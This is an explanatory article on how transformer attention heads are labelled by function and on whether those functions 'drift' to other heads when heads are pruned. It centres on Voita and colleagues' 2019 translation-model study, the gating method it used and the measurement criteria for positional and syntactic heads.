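# How attention heads change function when other heads are pruned

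## What is an attention head, and what counts as its function?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models and machine translation systems. For each piece of text the network processes, a head determines which other pieces to take information from. A transformer can contain dozens to thousands of heads, and many follow a regular pattern. One head, for example, almost always takes information from the previous word, while another mostly links verbs to their objects. Researchers call this pattern the head's function.

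A trained transformer often keeps working after losing a large share of its heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) reported that as a translation model was pruned, some functions began to "drift" to the remaining heads. Whether that description is right depends a good deal on how we define a head's function.

### Tokens, layers, encoder and decoder

Transformers work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the paper's base model. These vectors don't encode word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each one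 a positional encoding, a pattern of sine and cosine values that varies with position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A translation model has two stacks, an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens it has already produced. In the base model, each stack has six layers, and each encoder layer has eight attention heads working in parallel, followed by a small two-layer feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is therefore the only part of the encoder that can move information from one word's vector to another's. The attention and feed-forward parts each add their result to the vector they received instead of replacing it, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

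The 2019 observation concerns the encoder's 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. Encoder heads can attend to both earlier and later words. Vaswani and colleagues blocked attention to later words in the decoder, because it would give heads access to the tokens the model has yet to predict. Most of today's large language models have only a decoder, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their heads have the same parts as the translation model's heads but cannot attend to the next word.

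### The attention formula

Each head multiplies the vector of every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of token would be relevant to this one. The key encodes what a token offers for matching, and the value holds the information that moves if the match is good. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

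where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one row per token, and d is the length of a query or key (64 in the base model).

QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which gives one score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of the two vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so at d = 64 a typical score would have a magnitude of about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the softmax into a region where training makes almost no progress. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors. A head "attends most" to the token with the largest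 weight.

Eight heads produce eight such averages for every token. Vaswani and colleagues place them end to end, which restores the length of 512, and multiply the result by one more learned matrix, the output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is the same as cutting the output matrix into eight blocks, multiplying each head's average by its own block, and adding the results.

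In the second way of writing it, removing a head drops one term from a sum. The other heads in the same layer receive the same input as before, so their outputs don't change. Heads in later layers receive altered vectors, so their attention can change even though their weights stay the same.

### Where a head looks and what it passes on

For a single token i, a head's output is the sum over all tokens j of the weight A(i, j) times the vector of token j, multiplied by the value matrix and the head's block of the output matrix. The weights depend only on the queries and keys, while the information moved under given weights depends only on the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves are completely separable. They suggest a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records all the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen.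 Anything a head still does in the second run comes from its value and output matrices.

The half that determines where a head attends is much easier to study. According to *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), an attention pattern can be plotted directly, whereas a value vector is a dense list of numbers whose individual entries need not match anything a person could name. So most function labels describe only where a head attends. Voita and colleagues used three: attention to a neighbouring word, attention to a word in a given grammatical relation, and attention to the rarest words in the sentence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still assigns each head's role from its average attention weights and uses a separate score for what the head copies.

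*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) shows how much such labels can miss. In its example, the answer to a question is the name Yuki, but the relevant words in the text are "Eiffel Tower". One head gives those words an attention weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing towards "Yuki". A ranking by attention wrongly places it above another head, which gives the words a weight of only 0.08 but whose output pushes the model strongly towards the right name.

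Gema and colleagues then tested this on real models by ranking heads according to what each one writes towards the correct answer. In Qwen3-8B, an open language model, switching off the top 50 heads on this ranking cut the score for answers of this sort from 0.401 to zero, while switching off the top 50 on the best older, attention-based ranking cut it only to 0.292. Not all of that gap comes from ignoring what heads write, because an attention-only ranking built otherwise like their own cut the score to 0.148. In a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, switching off the top 20 heads on the attention-only ranking even did more damage, leaving a score of 0.118 against 0.369 for their ranking. Attention patterns do carry information about which heads matter, but they are not a reliable guide on their own.

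### Dependency relations, and two heads on one sentence

A dependency relation is a grammatical link between two words, one of which depends on the other. De Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Dependencies*, describe a scheme for labelling such links that researchers have applied to more than 100 languages. One of their examples, with an adjective added, contains all four of the relations that Voita and colleagues studied:

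*The army completely destroyed the old city.*

"Army" is the subject of "destroyed" (labeled nsubj), and "city" is its direct object (dobj in the older Universal Dependencies labels, obj in the newer ones). "Completely" is an adverbial modifier of "destroyed" (advmod), and "old" is an adjectival modifier of "city" (amod).

A positional head nearly always attends most to the token at one fixed distance, in practice the previous or the next one. A syntactic head attends to words in a given dependency relation more often than a fixed distance would explain. The table compares the two types on the example, treating each word as one token. Each relation appears twice because a head can attend from either word to the other.

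| Relation | Attending from | Syntactic head | Previous-token head | Next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | destroyed | army | completely | the |
| Subject | army | destroyed | The | completely |
| Object | destroyed | city | completely | the |
| Object | city | destroyed | old | full stop |
| Adjective | city | old | old | full stop |
| Adjective | old | city | the | city |
| Adverb | destroyed | completely | completely | the |
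| Adverb | completely | destroyed | army | destroyed |

In four of the eight rows, a positional head picks the same word as the syntactic head. Without the adverb, they also agree on the subject relation. In "The army destroyed the old city", a previous-token head attends from the verb to its subject, so a reader could not tell from this sentence alone whether the head follows position or grammar.

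In English, a head that attends to a fixed relative position will often land on a syntactically related word, though much more often for some relations than for others. According to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* for a collection of annotated English web texts, 97% of adjectival modifiers come before the word they modify, at an average distance of 1.38 words, where 1 means directly adjacent. Subjects also come first in 96% of cases, but their average distance is 2.53 words. A next-token head will therefore often land on the noun that an adjective modifies, while a previous-token head will more often miss a verb's subject. To account for this, researchers compare a candidate syntactic head with a positional baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the relation's most common relative position.

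The two types of head also use different information. For one sine–cosine pair of frequency ω, the dot product of the encodings at positions p and q equals cos(ω(p − q)), which depends only on the distance between the positions. Elhage and colleagues observe that shifting a position by a fixed amount rotates such a pair. A head's query and key matrices can apply this rotation so that the match is best at q = p − 1, which produces a previous-token head that can ignore what the words are. A head that finds a subject several words away needs queries and keys that reflect the words themselves. But both kinds of information are in the same vectors and pass through the same matrices, so a head can use both.

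### Three meanings of "function"

Suppose a head in an English–Russian model attends from "destroyed" to "army". If a head's function means what it attends to, this is its function, and the attention weights are enough to establish it.

A plot of the head's attention weights doesn't show how its output affects the prediction. The ending of a Russian past-tense verb depends on the gender and number of its subject, so the head might add information to the vector of "destroyed" that the decoder needs to choose the ending. It might instead add something else about the army, or something that no later part of the model uses. The plot looks the same in each case, as *Legible-by-Construction* would lead one to expect.

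A head's function can also mean what the model loses without it. If the head is the only source of the information needed to choose verb endings, removing it produces wrong endings. If a second head supplies the same information, the translation may not change at all.

A head's attention pattern can differ from its effect on the model's output. According to *HydraHead* (2026), a head may attend strongly to a token while later parts of the network override its contribution, and a head with diffuse attention may carry the decisive signal in its output. A small drop in performance after removal is also weak evidence that a head does nothing. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the example of two components that do the same work, where removing either one hurts performance only slightly but removing both hurts it a lot.

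A large loss when a head is removed does not show what the head does, either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance (the behaviour changes when one interferes with a part) from causal role (the operation that the part performs). In their example, singing breaks down at once when researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, but the bird recovers when they destroy the region permanently. The immediate breakdown came from the disturbance to other regions downstream, so it did not prove that the region itself was needed for song. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) separates three similar questions for language models: what a head's output represents, whether restoring that output should make the correct answer more probable, and whether removing a growing set of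 such heads changes behaviour.

Voita and colleagues based their positional and syntactic labels on attention weights, so the "drift" they reported in 2019 is a change in what heads attend to. What those heads contribute to the translation may also have changed, but the labels do not measure that.

### Pruning, ablation and fine-tuning

Researchers remove heads in two ways, for different purposes. One is ablation, which means switching off a part of the network, or replacing its output, to see what changes, without retraining. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts, which, as Kadem and Zheng explain, lowers the risk of feeding later layers values that never occur in normal operation. Ablation leaves every weight in the network unchanged, so the experimenter can switch the head back on.

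Pruning removes heads permanently, often to make a model smaller or faster. On its own, it has the same effect on the output as zero ablation. But researchers often combine it with fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model, which changes the weights of the remaining parts. Voita and colleagues did both at once by continuing to train the encoder with a penalty that pushed it to shut down heads. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder could not take over the functions of pruned encoder heads.

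A head that survives this procedure may receive different input, because heads in earlier layers are gone, and it may have learned different weights. Either change could alter what it attends to. An ablation can change only the input, so a head that behaves differently afterward must be responding to the removal of other heads within the same pass through the network.

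## What was observed when heads were removed from a translation model?

The idea that functions can move from one attention head to another dates from a paper that Voita and colleagues presented at the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They wanted to know which encoder heads a translation model depends on and whether those heads have roles that a person can recognise, rather than to study how functions move. Many heads had no recognisable role. These heads might have been redundant, or they might have done something vital that was harder to describe, so the researchers pruned heads to find out.

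Other researchers were pruning the heads of translation models at about the same time. *Plug-in, Trainable Gate for Streamlining Arbitrary Neural Networks* (April 2019) also put a trainable gate on every head. On English–German translation, this method kept 38% of the heads and lost only 0.18 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches reference translations. That paper aimed to make many kinds of networks smaller. Voita and colleagues also examined what the surviving heads attended to, and their remark about drift comes from that examination.

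### The models and their training data

All the models had the dimensions of the transformer base model, with 48 attention heads in the encoder and 96 in the decoder. Half of the decoder's heads were self-attention heads, which attend to the translation produced so far, and half were decoder–encoder heads, which attend to the encoder's output.

Voita and colleagues trained three models to translate from English, one each into Russian, German and French. They used 2.5 million sentence pairs per language from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, so that the amount of data would not cause differences between the models. They trained a fourth model on 6 million English–Russian pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles.

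WMT sentences averaged 24 tokens, and subtitles averaged 8. About 9% of subjects in the WMT data were in the first or second person ("I", "we", "you"), compared with 53% in the subtitles. A Russian verb changes its ending with the person of its subject. Voita and colleagues suspected that this difference explained why the subtitle model had more accurate heads for linking verbs to their subjects, but they left the question to future work.

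Only the two English–Russian models were pruned. The German and French models were used to check that the same types of head appear with other target languages.

### Which heads mattered, and what they attended to

To rank the heads, Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that other researchers had developed to find which pixels an image classifier relies on. It starts with the score the model gives its preferred next token and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's value of 10 is the sum of contributions of 6, 3 and 1, those three neurons receive 60%, 30% and 10% of its relevance. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer.

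A head's relevance to one prediction is the summed relevance of its neurons, divided by the total for all heads in its layer. Voita and colleagues averaged this share over every step of translating a development set, a collection of sentences kept apart for evaluation. The ranking compares heads only within a layer, so it cannot be used to tell whether a head in layer 2 matters more than one in layer 5. The relevance values are also approximate, because the calculation ignores the network's nonlinear activation functions.

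In every layer, a few heads ranked far above the rest in relevance. Voita and colleagues also used a much simpler measure, calling a head "confident" if its largest attention weight was high on average, excluding attention to the end-of-sentence marker. Confident heads were mostly also the relevant ones, with one clear exception in the first layer.

They then looked at the attention patterns of individual heads, especially the high-ranking ones, and identified three functions:

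- **Positional heads** had to attend most to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. They were largely the same heads that scored highest on relevance and confidence. In every positional head, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8.
- **Syntactic heads** had to beat the positional baseline by at least 10%. Several heads often shared the same relation.
- **The rare-word head** appeared once in each of the four models, always in the first layer.

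Confidence matched relevance except in the rare-word head, which had by far the highest relevance in its layer even though its largest attention weight was low on average. In the subtitle model, Voita and colleagues tested this head on sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent. It attended most to the rarest token in 66% of these sentences, and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, it attended most to one of the two rarest in more than half of such sentences.

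### A gate on every head

To prune the models, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head by a number called a gate:

MultiHead(Q, K, V) = Concat(g₁·head₁, …, g₈·head₈)Wᴼ

Here "Concat" means placing the heads' outputs end to end, and Wᴼ is the output matrix. A gate of 1 leaves a head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. Each head's gate is the same for every input sentence.

Ordinary training cannot use the most direct penalty for keeping heads, which is the number of non-zero gates (the L₀ norm). Training changes each number in the network according to the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. When a gate falls from 0.8 to 0.7, or even to 0.01, the count of non-zero gates stays the same. It drops by one only when the gate reaches exactly zero. The gradient of the penalty is therefore zero when the gate is non-zero and undefined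 when the gate is zero. Testing every combination of heads is also impractical, because 48 heads allow 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 281 trillion.

An L₁ penalty, which penalises the size of the gates, would have a usable gradient, but it would also shrink the gates of heads that the model needs. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) keeps a penalty based on the number of open gates, but makes the gates random and penalises the expected number. A gate that is open with probability 0.7 adds 0.7 to the expected number, and this contribution changes smoothly with the probability.

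That solves only half of the problem, because the quality of the translation still depends on whether each gate happens to be open or closed, and a gradient cannot pass through an all-or-nothing draw. Louizos and colleagues therefore drew the gates from a distribution that they named the Hard Concrete distribution. It covers the whole range from 0 to 1 but also has a real chance of producing exactly 0 or exactly 1. Drawing a gate takes four steps:

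1. Draw a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The parameter log α, which training adjusts, makes high or low values more likely, and β controls how strongly the values bunch near the two ends.
3. Stretch the result so that it covers a slightly wider interval, for example from −0.1 to 1.1.
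4. Set everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1.

All the randomness comes from u, which has no trainable parameters. The remaining steps are ordinary arithmetic, so the gradient of the translation loss can pass through them to log α.

Louizos and colleagues illustrated the gate with an interval from −0.1 to 1.1 and β = 0.5. With these values and log α = 0, the gate is exactly 0 about 23% of the time, exactly 1 another 23%, and in between otherwise. Its chance of being nonzero is therefore about 77%, which falls to 14% at log α = −3 and rises to more than 98% at log α = 3. Training can thus close a gate or keep it open by adjusting one number per head.

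Louizos and colleagues had used such gates on smaller parts of a network, such as single neurons. Voita and colleagues applied them to whole heads and trained the model on this objective:

L(θ, φ) = L_xent(θ, φ) + λ · L_C(φ), where L_C(φ) = Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0 | φᵢ))

θ stands for the ordinary weights of the transformer and φ for the parameters of the gates. L_xent is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token. L_C is the expected number of open gates, and λ sets the price of keeping one open. Closing an open gate for good saves λ, so it lowers the total whenever the cross-entropy rises by less than that amount. The price is the same for all heads, and the labels "positional" and "syntactic" appear nowhere in the objective. If labelled heads survive more often than others, the reason must lie in what they do for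 the translation or in how easily the rest of the encoder can replace them.

A higher λ leaves fewer heads but does not fix their number in advance. Voita and colleagues tried different values to obtain models of different sizes. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) later introduced a method that lets the user choose the exact number and performs as well as or better than earlier methods. Researchers have since also used gates purely for analysis. *Causal Head Gating*, for example, uses them to sort the heads of Llama 3 language models by whether they help a task, interfere with it or make no difference.

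### What could change during pruning

Voita and colleagues added the gates to an already trained model, then continued training it on the new objective. In preliminary experiments this gave slightly better translations, by 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU, than using the penalty from the beginning or training a model with the same small number of heads from scratch.

Voita and colleagues drew new gate values for every batch of training sentences. Until a head's gate settled, the encoder therefore ran with the head in some batches and without it in others, and each batch adjusted the weights of the remaining parts. By the end of training, almost every gate was either open or closed with near certainty. The objective does not explicitly reward a fully open gate, and the researchers attributed the result to the noise in the draws, which discourages middle values. For testing, they set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever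 was more probable, which left a standard transformer with some of its heads missing.

In their experiments on encoder heads, Voita and colleagues froze the decoder to ensure that functions "do not migrate to the decoder". If the decoder had been trainable, it might have learned to identify the subject of a verb, which would have made drift in the encoder harder to detect. They were evidently already thinking of functions as something that can move.

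Attention in the frozen decoder could still change, because its heads received different vectors from the pruned encoder. But its weights could not adapt to them, so the encoder had to keep producing vectors that the old decoder could use. Everything inside the encoder could adapt, including the feed-forward networks and, in the released code, the vectors for the source tokens.

### How many heads the translation needed

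Translation quality barely fell with only a few heads left. On the subtitles, Voita and colleagues cut the encoder from 48 heads to 4 and lost 0.25 BLEU from the full model's 32.4. On WMT, which has longer sentences, 10 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model's 29.6.

The subtitle encoder had only four heads across its six layers, so at least two layers had no attention and passed no information between words.

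The heads that lasted longest were mostly those with a recognisable function. After about two-thirds of the heads in the subtitle encoder had been pruned, leaving 17, each function identified in the full model still had at least one head. Voita and colleagues took this as evidence that these functions are the most important. The result agreed with their relevance ranking, which they had computed by a different method before pruning.

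In *Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation*, Ondov, Wong and colleagues applied the same kind of pruning to an English–German model and saw a larger drop in quality. Their gates kept 11 of the 48 encoder heads, almost the same number as in the WMT experiment, but BLEU fell by 1.7 points, from 29.3 to 27.6. The language pair and the training differ, so the gap could have several causes, but a loss as small as 0.15 is clearly not guaranteed.

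The heads that remained after pruning included those that had been most accurate on grammar in the full model. One of these had been the most accurate head on ten of the fifteen dependency relations that Ondov and colleagues list, so a head can serve many relations before any pruning.

Ondov and colleagues also tried the reverse, turning off the 11 heads that the gates had kept and leaving the other 37 on. The model still reached 28.3 BLEU, and 28.09 after 4,000 more batches of training. This does not show that the gates kept the wrong heads, because a model with 37 heads has an advantage over one with 11. But if only those 11 heads had been able to do their work, the translations should have been much worse. Ondov and colleagues concluded that the functions may be spread more widely than the 2019 results suggested. If a head is kept under this kind of penalty, it is useful to the small model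 that remains, but the full model may still be able to do without it.

### The same heads, trained from scratch

Voita and colleagues tested whether a translation model that needs so few heads could start out with only those. They put gates on all three types of attention and pruned the whole model. They then trained new models from random weights, with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. The table gives the number of heads left and the BLEU scores.

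| Data | Encoder heads | Decoder self-attention heads | Decoder–encoder heads | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 (full model) | 48 | 48 | 29.6 (not pruned) | n/a |
| WMT | 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 12 | 21 | 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 8 | 13 | 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 (full model) | 48 | 48 | 32.4 (not pruned) | n/a |
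| Subtitles | 27 | 31 | 46 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 13 | 17 | 31 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| Subtitles | 6 | 9 | 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The pruned model did better in all seven comparisons. The gap was only 0.01 to 0.15 BLEU when more than half of the heads remained, but grew to 0.4 to 0.5 in the smallest models. Differences of a few hundredths mean little here, since on the subtitles the pruned model with 28 heads scored slightly higher than the one with 104. The larger gaps are more convincing because they recur on both data sets and in neighbouring rows.

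Voita and colleagues suggested that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model has only a few of them from the start. That would fit with the idea of drift, since a surviving head's function could then depend partly on its history in a larger network. But the comparison between pruned models and models trained from scratch measured only translation quality, not what the heads did. The heads in the models trained from scratch might have had the same roles and performed them less well. The pruned models also had an advantage because they started from weights already trained to translate.

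In *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, Behnke and Heafield (2020) applied the "lottery ticket hypothesis" to head pruning. This is the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could reach similar quality if trained by itself from the right starting weights. They pruned heads early in training instead of waiting for the full model to converge, and removed up to three-quarters of all heads. In one English–German model, removing 75% of the encoder's attention heads lowered its score by only 0.2 BLEU.

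In the experiment on all types of attention, pruning removed encoder heads first. In the first WMT row of the table, only 14 of 48 encoder heads remained, compared with 31 and 30 in the two groups of decoder heads. Decoder–encoder heads were the hardest to remove, which is unsurprising because the decoder has no other access to the source sentence. Within the decoder, self-attention heads survived mostly in the lower layers and decoder–encoder heads in the higher ones. Voita and colleagues inferred that the lower layers mainly model the target language, while the higher layers draw on the source sentence.

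### The chart and the sentence about drift

The evidence for drift comes only from the experiments on encoder heads alone in the English–Russian subtitle model. Voita and colleagues presented it in a colour-coded chart, where each column shows all the encoder heads remaining in one pruned model. The colours show the heads' functions in that model, using labels that were assigned after pruning rather than carried over from the full model.

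For heads with more than one function, the chart shows the number of functions. The paper's example is a head that attends both from subjects to verbs and from verbs to objects. Both functions are syntactic, so a head shown in two colours is not necessarily a positional head that has gained a syntactic function.

The columns of the chart are separate models, not successive stages of one model losing its heads. Voita and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train the full model with different values of λ. Within each column, they sorted the heads from all layers by function, so a reader cannot follow, say, the third head of layer 2 from one model to the next. The chart shows which functions are present at each size and how they are divided among the heads.

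Voita and colleagues write that in models with fewer heads, some functions "drift" (their quotation marks) to other heads. They give one example: "we see positional heads starting to track syntactic dependencies". They add that this is why some heads have more than one colour at certain stages. The claim takes up one sentence, directly after the observation about the model with 17 heads.

The sentence does not specify which positional heads changed, how many there were or which dependency relations they began to track. No table accompanies it, and the paper gives no accuracies for the same head before and after pruning. The abstract, the list of key findings and the conclusion do not mention drift either. They do state that important heads can have "one or more" functions, but this does not imply that pruning changed those functions.

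The released code's instructions explain how to repeat the pruning, plot the attention of encoder heads and list the heads that a run has removed. They do not explain how to assign functions to the heads or redraw the chart, so anyone who wants to check the claim has to rebuild that step from the criteria in the paper. Elena Voita's later talk, *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, covers the 2019 study's findings on the importance of the heads and their three roles, but not how heads change function during pruning.

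## How is a change in a head's function measured?

To show that a head has changed function, researchers need to assign it a function before and after pruning, using the same rule both times. Voita and colleagues had one rule for positional heads and another for syntactic heads, and a head could satisfy both. Each rule gives a yes-or-no label by comparing a percentage with a threshold. A small shift in attention can change the label if the head's percentage is near the threshold, while a large shift far from it may not.

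### The criteria from 2019

A head counts as positional if it attends most to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.

To find syntactic heads, Voita and colleagues ran a parser, a program that labels dependency relations, on many sentences outside the models' training data. They then calculated each head's accuracy on four relations, in both directions. For example, accuracy from verb to subject is the share of verbs with a subject for which the head gives its largest weight to that subject. A head counts as syntactic if at least one of these eight accuracies beats the positional baseline by 10%.

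Voita and colleagues excluded the end-of-sentence marker when they looked for the largest weight. If a head gives this marker a weight of 0.90, a verb's subject 0.06, and the other words 0.04 in total, it counts as attending to the subject, although the subject supplies only 6% of the weighted average that the head passes on.

### What "10% higher" means

The 2019 paper does not specify whether "10% higher" means ten percentage points or a tenth more than the baseline. The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each relation in the two unpruned English–Russian models, with the gain over the baseline calculated both ways.

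| Attending from → to | WMT: best head / baseline | Gain in points | Relative gain | Subtitles: best head / baseline | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 10 | 29% | 77 / 45 | 32 | 71% |
| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 17 | 49% | 70 / 45 | 25 | 56% |
| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 37 | 90% | 61 / 46 | 15 | 33% |
| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 32 | 78% | 84 / 46 | 38 | 83% |
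| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 2 | 3% | 81 / 80 | 1 | 1% |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 10 | 14% | 81 / 80 | 1 | 1% |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 2 | 4% | 38 / 33 | 5 | 15% |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 6 | 13% | 42 / 33 | 9 | 27% |

In the WMT model, the best head for attending from an adverb to its verb scores 52, against a baseline of 46. The head passes if the 10% margin is relative, which requires a score of 50.6, but fails if the margin is in percentage points, which requires 56.

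The same thing happens in both adverb rows for the subtitle model, the model behind the remark about drift. The full model has heads that track adverbs on one reading and none on the other. It has no heads that track adjectives on either reading, because its best head for them is only one point above the baseline. The subject and object relations pass on both readings, most by a wide margin, so at least some heads clearly do more than follow a fixed distance.

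### How small a change can be

Suppose a text of 1,000 one-word tokens contains 120 verbs with subjects. For 54 of these verbs, the subject is the word directly before the verb. A head that always attends most to the previous token therefore finds 54 of the 120 subjects, or 45%. This equals the positional baseline, so the head is positional but not syntactic. The numbers are invented, except for the 45% baseline, which matches the one for subjects in the subtitle data.

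Now suppose that after pruning, the head attends to the subject for 12 more verbs, whose subjects are further away, and still attends to the previous token everywhere else. It now attends to the subject for 66 of 120 verbs, or 55%, and passes the syntactic criterion on either reading of "10%". But its attention has shifted in only 12 of 1,000 cases, or 1.2%. It still attends most to the previous token in the other 98.8%, so it keeps its positional label too. If the 10% is relative, a shift on 6 verbs is enough to pass the syntactic criterion.

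The head could find many more subjects without losing the positional label. If it found the subjects of all 120 verbs, it would have redirected 66 tokens, or 6.6%, and would still attend to the previous token 93.4% of the time. "Positional heads starting to track syntactic dependencies" could therefore describe a head that has become perfect at finding subjects or one that has barely changed. Both would have the same labels, so only the accuracies would distinguish them.

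Positional heads are also closer to the syntactic threshold than most other heads. The previous-token head in the example starts at 45% and needs to gain 10 points to reach it, while a head that attends to subjects only 10% of the time would need to gain 45. If pruning changed all heads by a similar small amount, the positional ones would be the most likely to be relabeled "syntactic".

Beating the baseline does not prove that a head follows grammar, either. A head that attends from each verb to the nearest noun on its left would find many subjects that a previous-token head misses, but in "The army of the north destroyed the city", it would pick "north" instead of "army". Its accuracy might still be well above the baseline, which only accounts for a single fixed distance.

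Distance matters in newer models as well. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a simple classifier could recover the syntactic links between words from the vectors inside five language models. On average, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. The typical distance between related words, and how much it varied, explained much of the difference in accuracy between syntactic relations. These results are for token vectors, not individual heads, but a syntax score that ignores distance will probably be misleading for both.

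### One score for every function

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers used different scores and thresholds for different functions, and that the 10% margin was a subjective choice. They proposed a single score for all functions, with a statistical test.

Their method starts from an attention sieve, which is the set of tokens that a head with a given function should attend to. For the subject function, the sieve of a verb is its subject. For the "local" function, it is the token itself and the two tokens on either side. Pande and colleagues then calculated the sieve bias:

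β = (Σₛ A(t, s) / |S|) / (Σⱼ A(t, j) / |I|)

Here A(t, s) is the attention weight from token t to a token s in the sieve, and |S| and |I| are the numbers of tokens in the sieve and the input. The numerator is the average weight inside the sieve, and the denominator is the average over the whole input. A head that attends equally to every token scores 1.

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so the denominator is 1/|I|. In a 40-token input, a head that gives a verb's subject a weight of 0.3 has a sieve bias of 0.3 × 40 = 12.

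Pande and colleagues set the threshold at 3, the first whole number above the average score of about 2.8. In a 40-token input, a head scores 3 if it puts an attention weight of only 0.075 on a single subject, or a total of 0.375 on the five tokens of a local sieve.

A head's score varies a lot from one input to another, and a few very high values can lift the average above 3. Pande and colleagues therefore calculated the score on 1,000 inputs and tested whether the true mean was above 3, using

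z = (average score − 3) / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of inputs. They assigned the function only if the one-tailed p-value was below 0.05, meaning that so high an average would occur less than 5% of the time if the true mean were 3. Almost every case was clear, with only 1.8% of the p-values between 0.05 and 0.95.

This method and the 2019 criteria can disagree about the same head. In a 40-token input, the head that gives 0.90 of its attention to the end-of-sentence marker and 0.06 to the subject has a sieve bias of 2.4 for the subject. That is below the threshold, but the head counts towards syntactic accuracy under the 2019 rule. Another head might give 0.5 to the previous token and 0.1 to the subject. Its sieve bias for the subject is 4, which is above the threshold, but only the previous token counts under the 2019 rule.

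The test accounts for chance variation between inputs, but it doesn't include a positional baseline. If a head gives all its attention to the previous token, and 45% of subjects in the text directly precede their verbs, its average weight on the subject is 0.45. In 40-token inputs, its average subject score is then 18, six times the threshold, so it would pass as a subject head even though its attention depends only on position. It would not qualify as a subject head under the 2019 rule, although that rule is vague.

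### Overlapping functions without pruning

Pande and colleagues applied their test to BERT, an encoder-only language model. They fine-tuned it separately for four tasks: two on recognising paraphrases, one on matching questions with answers, and one on sentiment. Each fine-tuned model had all 144 of its heads.

Across the tasks, 42.1% to 88.8% of the syntactic heads were also local, with an average of 70.9%. The syntactic and local scores had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Subject heads often overlapped with heads that attend to following tokens, and object heads with heads that attend to preceding ones, as expected from English word order if the dependent attends to its verb. In the question-answer matching model, one head passed the test for eight of the nine more detailed functions.

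Pande and colleagues attributed the overlap to the short distance between most related words. The missing baseline also increases the overlap. Their "local" function is broader than the 2019 "positional" function, because it covers five positions instead of one and has no 90% requirement. The 70.9% therefore can't be used to estimate how many of Voita and colleagues' syntactic heads were positional. But it does show that a head can easily have two labels in an unpruned model, so finding such a head after pruning is not evidence that its function changed.

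Pande and colleagues also measured change directly by comparing the average sieve bias before and after fine-tuning. Roles changed mainly in the last four of the 12 layers, where heads attended less to special markers, especially the one that separates two sentences, and more to tokens in their own sentence. The averages for the first eight layers hardly changed.

But those averages each cover all the heads in a group of four layers. If one head stopped tracking subjects and another in the same group started, the average could stay the same. Comparing the averages can show that a group has changed as a whole, but it can miss drift, meaning the movement of a function from one head to another.

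### Attention scores in recent language models

Most research on syntax in language models still relies on observation. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles in *The Grammar of Transformers* and found that only 19% used methods that intervene on the model. They recommended combining observation with intervention. The review excluded encoder–decoder models such as those used for translation.

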